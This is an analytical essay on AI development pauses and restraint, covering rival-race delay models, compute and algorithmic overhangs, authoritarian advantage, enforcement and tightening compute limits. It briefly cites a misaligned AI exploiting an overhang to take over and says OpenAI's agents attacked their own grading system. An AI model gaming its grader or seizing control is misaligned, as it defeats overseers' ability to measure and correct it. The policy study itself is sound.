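The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who don't know which direction the second-best policy lies in should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions support leaving things as they are, and that more realistic ones support no policy in general. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem beyond economics but stresses that its warning applies only under specific conditions. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the result concerns the ratios between competing quantities, so it reveals little about whether to move toward an ideal. A careful developer therefore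 has to estimate the effects of its own restraint.

Turnovsky also points out that a government can sometimes cancel the original distortion and reach the ideal. For dangerous technology, that would mean making the careless developers wait too.

### How long to wait when a rival will not

The technology in the earlier example carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Research reduces that risk at a proportional rate (k) of 0.2 a year, while civilization faces a background risk (h) of 0.1 per cent a year. If nobody else can build the technology, the best delay is about 18 years. In a second scenario, a less careful rival has about a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing its own version, which carries a 30 per cent risk, and whoever launches first decides the outcome for everyone.

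If the rival finishes while you are waiting, the world faces a 30 per cent risk instead of P, the risk you had reached. Waiting therefore has an extra yearly cost of 0.1(0.3 − P), and it pays only until

kP = h(1 − P) + 0.1(0.3 − P)

With these numbers, P is 0.031/0.301, or about 10 per cent, which you reach after about 3.3 years.

| Planned delay | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a rival | With the careless rival |
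|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 84% | 82% |
| 3.3 years | 89% | 84% |
| 5 years | 92% | 83% |
| 18 years | 98% | 74% |

A rival shortens the best delay from 18 years to three, and makes an 18-year delay worse than none. If you stop for good, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 69 per cent. But any delay of less than about nine years is still better than launching at once, so the rival is a poor reason not to wait.

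A faster rival shortens the best delay further. If the rival had a 30 per cent chance of finishing each year, the best delay would be only about six months, and if that chance were above 39 per cent, it would be best to launch immediately.

If the rival starts out no more dangerous than you are, the best delay depends on whether its safety keeps improving. If it uses the same safety research, its risk always equals yours, so you have no safety reason to finish first and the best delay returns to 18 years. If its risk instead stays at 20 per cent while yours falls, it becomes more dangerous than you as you wait, and the best delay is about 5.3 years.

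Sharing safety research can therefore matter more than the rival's initial carelessness. Suppose the rival adopts the research you publish, so its risk falls as yours does but stays one and a half times as high. The best delay is then about 17 years, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 84 to 89 per cent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a careless rival may ignore much of the research.

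*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of living with the present one. A pause removes only the first danger, but research during the pause can reduce the second. If research reduces the second danger at a proportional rate of 0.1 a month, a 12-month pause brings as much exposure to it as seven months at the initial level. If research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure to the present system's danger.

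### Which harms go with which kind of restraint

Critics of slowing down mention several other harms, which depend heavily on whether a firm, a country or a group of countries is holding back.

| Possible harm | One firm's exit | Domestic law | International regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers lose influence | Likely if the firm was ahead | Likely abroad, and at home if the law has gaps | Likely if some states refuse or cheat |
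| Capabilities build up and then jump | Unlikely, since others carry on | Possible | Most likely |
| Authoritarian states gain ground | Small, if other domestic firms are close | Likely | Depends on the terms |
| Enforcement concentrates power | No | Slight | Serious |
| A botched effort causes a backlash | Slight | Possible | Possible |

### Careful developers lose influence

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicts that if Western countries paused AI and others did not, the researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to get ahead while they could.

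The safety researcher Rohin Shah worries that attempts to slow AI will mostly penalise cautious companies. If campaigners win public support for limits on companies that say they are building general AI, the limits may apply to companies with safety teams but miss those that dismiss talk of general AI and say they just make powerful tools.

Lawmakers can avoid much of Shah's problem by basing the limits on what a system can do or how much computing power went into it, whatever its makers call it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within a country. Governments already forbid some biological and chemical weapons research, and Carlsmith thinks serious enforcement usually deters most people. An illegal laboratory would also need a lot of computing power, which is harder to hide than a few researchers. These replies do not help with laboratories abroad, so Belrose's objection is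 stronger against a national pause than against an international one.

Whether one firm's exit is harmful depends on its position in the race. *Pause from behind losing heroically* describes a race between two developers in which, under certain conditions, the one in second place does best to stop and to signal this credibly. The leader can then spend longer on safety without fear of losing. If the leader stops instead, its influence passes to the firm in second place. A careful firm can therefore do more good by leaving when it is behind than when it is ahead, provided that the leader then slows down.

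### Unused computing power and ideas

During a pause, chips may keep getting cheaper and researchers may keep finding better algorithms, while nobody uses them to train more powerful models. People who study AI call this build-up an overhang. When the pause ends, developers could use all of these improvements at once.

Belrose notes that the computing power available for a given price doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. A sudden jump would give people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour before it did serious harm. Belrose thinks that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such jumps, so a pause could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Shah adds that an overhang would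 make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because it would have more computing power and better algorithms.

Algorithms would contribute much more than chips to the overhang from a short pause. At Belrose's rate, hardware would become about 2.3 times as cost-effective in three years. If algorithms kept reducing the computing power needed by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they would reduce it by a factor of 216 over the same period. A pause that banned only large training runs could therefore create a large overhang quickly, unless the lack of large experiments slowed progress in algorithms.

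The research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. One reader replied that AI might be different because its progress may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas most technologies are limited by the pace of research on the technology itself. The lack of precedents is therefore only mildly reassuring.

A better reply is that a jump after a pause would probably take AI no further than it would have gone without the pause. The damage would come from skipping intermediate models that people could have learned from. A government can reduce this damage by raising its limits in steps, so that developers build and study those models. Belrose agrees that this would help but expects a real pause to end hurriedly, because countries outside it would be catching up. An overhang would therefore result partly from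 incomplete participation. When a single firm stops, there is little overhang, because its competitors keep using the new chips and ideas.

Overhangs also make an international agreement more fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing power continues to grow. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years of compliance it would need less than six months. Inspectors would then have about half as long to discover cheating and respond to it.

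### Authoritarian states gain ground

Carlsmith worries that democracies could lose their lead if they show restraint. They might regulate their own companies while authoritarian governments did not, or an international pause might give those governments time to catch up. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could use AI to achieve permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off. Some of them doubt that permanent authoritarianism could be nearly as bad as extinction, or that anyone could control superintelligence, but he does not think either doubt justifies ignoring the problem.

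One can include this worry in the delay calculation by giving survival under the rival a lower value. If it is worth only 80 per cent as much as survival under your own country, the rival's launch is as bad as if it carried a 44 per cent risk of catastrophe, and your best delay falls from 3.3 years to about 1.5. If it is worth less than about 58 per cent as much, your best delay is zero.

The result is very different if your own technology is more dangerous. When your risk starts at 50 per cent and the rival's stays at 60 per cent, you should wait about 3.3 years even if you value survival under the rival at only 58 per cent. Fear of an authoritarian victory is therefore a good argument for hurrying only if your own version is already reasonably safe or waiting would not make it much safer.

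An agreement could also freeze every country in its current position, which would preserve the democracies' lead. Carlsmith thinks this is possible in principle but expects that under real agreements the democracies would lose some of their lead. He also summarises a different approach, proposed by Dario Amodei in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, deny chips to its adversaries and develop AI quickly enough to gain military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Such a coalition could use its lead to enforce safety limits on everyone, but it would first have to race to gain that lead, and it would hold enormous power if it succeeded.

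### Enforcement concentrates power

Belrose argues that enforcing a worldwide ban would require something like a global government, which could lead to permanent tyranny. Belrose would therefore oppose a global pause even if it were achievable. Concentration of power is also the harm that most worries Carlsmith, but he supports efforts to make restraint possible.

Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is much less dangerous in this respect. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft are safe without building any, and several companies can still compete to make them. An AI regulator could likewise review a company's evidence of safety without controlling its models or revealing its secrets to competitors.

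Setting up such a regulator for the whole world would be much harder. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors might need to know how its developers had built it. If some inspectors were Chinese or secretly working for China, the United States would expect its methods to leak. China would have the same worry about American inspectors. The two countries could avoid this problem by sharing all their secrets or merging their projects, but the country in the lead would lose its advantage, and a single organisation might end up controlling the technology. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. Carlsmith is wary of that even if the country is a democracy.

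Secret research is another problem. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than controls on computing to be confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms. Threats to attack suspicious projects could deter cheating but would also make war between great powers more likely. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope that countries will restrain one another by sabotaging dangerous projects, without any central authority. Carlsmith thinks this would be unstable because it would stop working as soon as one country learned to defend itself against sabotage.

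However, uncontrolled AI development could also concentrate power in a company or government that gets far enough ahead. A delay would give people time to strengthen the institutions that keep such power in check. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might join an agreement in order to keep another country from becoming dominant. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and ending their powers on a fixed date unless governments renew them.

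The severity of this harm depends largely on how long the restraint has to last. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing might be enough for at least a few years. A ban lasting decades would also have to restrict research and would need the surveillance that makes Belrose's fear of tyranny plausible.

### A botched effort causes a backlash

Bostrom warns in the abstract of his paper on timing that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Belrose expects real pauses to be poorly implemented. Companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a powerful model, for instance by building models with fewer parameters but using them more efficiently. Safety researchers would have to wait for officials to approve their experiments. The decision about when to end the pause would become part of a culture war and depend little on how safe the technology was. An exemption for national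 security could also move the most dangerous work into military laboratories, where outsiders would know even less about it.

Carlsmith also worries that clumsy restrictions could polarise people without making anyone safer. But he points out that opponents of all restraint have no plan for situations where humanity must slow down to survive. Belrose's predictions are plausible, but many concern a sudden national pause with badly drafted rules, so they are better arguments for careful preparation than for never pausing.

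Belrose also wrote when GPT-4 was the most capable model, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. That optimism is harder to maintain for today's models, because OpenAI's agents attacked their own grading system.

### Speeding up protection

Differential technology development means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, by speeding up the first, slowing the second, or both. For AI, protective work includes safety research, better security, and ways to verify what other developers are doing. Defences against engineered diseases would also help, since they would reduce the damage people could do with AI.

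The example with the careless rival shows why this is attractive. If faster safety research doubled k to 0.4, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 84 to 88 per cent, assuming you chose the best delay in each case. Halving the rival's yearly chance of finishing would help almost as much, raising it to 87 per cent. But a careful developer can work on speeding up safety research without anyone else's agreement and without giving up its lead.

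It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Belrose calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", because techniques that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful. A company could therefore describe nearly all its work as safety research. It helps to ask who benefits if a careless developer gets the result. A vaccine still protects people if a careless developer copies it, but a method for making AI agents more reliable might help that developer build something dangerous.

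Another approach is to build different kinds of AI. *Keep The Future Human* advocates powerful tools and narrow systems instead of superintelligence or machines that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. It compares the tools to a chainsaw and the machines to a pet tiger, since both can hurt people but only the tiger is inherently unsafe. Such tools might provide many of AI's benefits during a slowdown, so people would lose less by waiting. Carlsmith likes the general idea but suspects that relying on tools will mean giving up more of those benefits than advocates hope. A company that sold only tools would also be under pressure to make them more autonomous if customers preferred its competitors' agents.

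### Deciding when work may resume

A slowdown is less likely to become permanent or end in a panic if people agree in advance on what would allow development to continue. Carlsmith favours a staged slowdown, in which the standards for continuing might also change if unapproved projects started to catch up.

The delay calculation supports this. Without a rival, the careful developer should launch when its risk has fallen to about 0.5 per cent, but with the careless rival it should launch when its risk is about 10 per cent. A law that fixed the standard at 0.5 per cent would be right in the first case and do serious harm in the second. But a standard that changes with the competition gives developers a reason to exaggerate that competition. Someone who would not profit from an early launch should therefore assess the rival and ask whether it could be slowed down instead.

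Countries that distrust one another would find it harder to agree that a standard had been met, because inspectors would need to see their secrets. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral inspectors as possible solutions, but does not claim that either would be enough. If neither works, countries may have to choose between sharing more than they would like and stopping without an agreed way to restart.

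### Limits that tighten

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power, so Carlsmith suggests that an agreement should tighten its limits over time. The table shows how far a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have to fall to keep the most capable permitted model from improving.

| Years since the agreement | If the computing power needed falls sixfold a year | If it falls threefold a year |
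|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, the limit would be almost 8,000 times lower after five years. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller projects, and many more people could afford to run one. Cheaper chips would make inspection even harder. The limit would also affect ordinary companies and universities, which might have supported the agreement when it applied only to a few giant laboratories.

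Slowing algorithmic progress would help more than lowering the limit faster. In the slower column, the limit after five years is about 32 times higher than in the faster one, so inspectors could still focus on larger projects. Countries might slow progress somewhat without spying on researchers, by restricting the computing power available for large experiments and protecting the algorithms that approved laboratories discover. Those laboratories would have to keep some of their methods secret, which would make it harder to share the safety research that careless developers need most.
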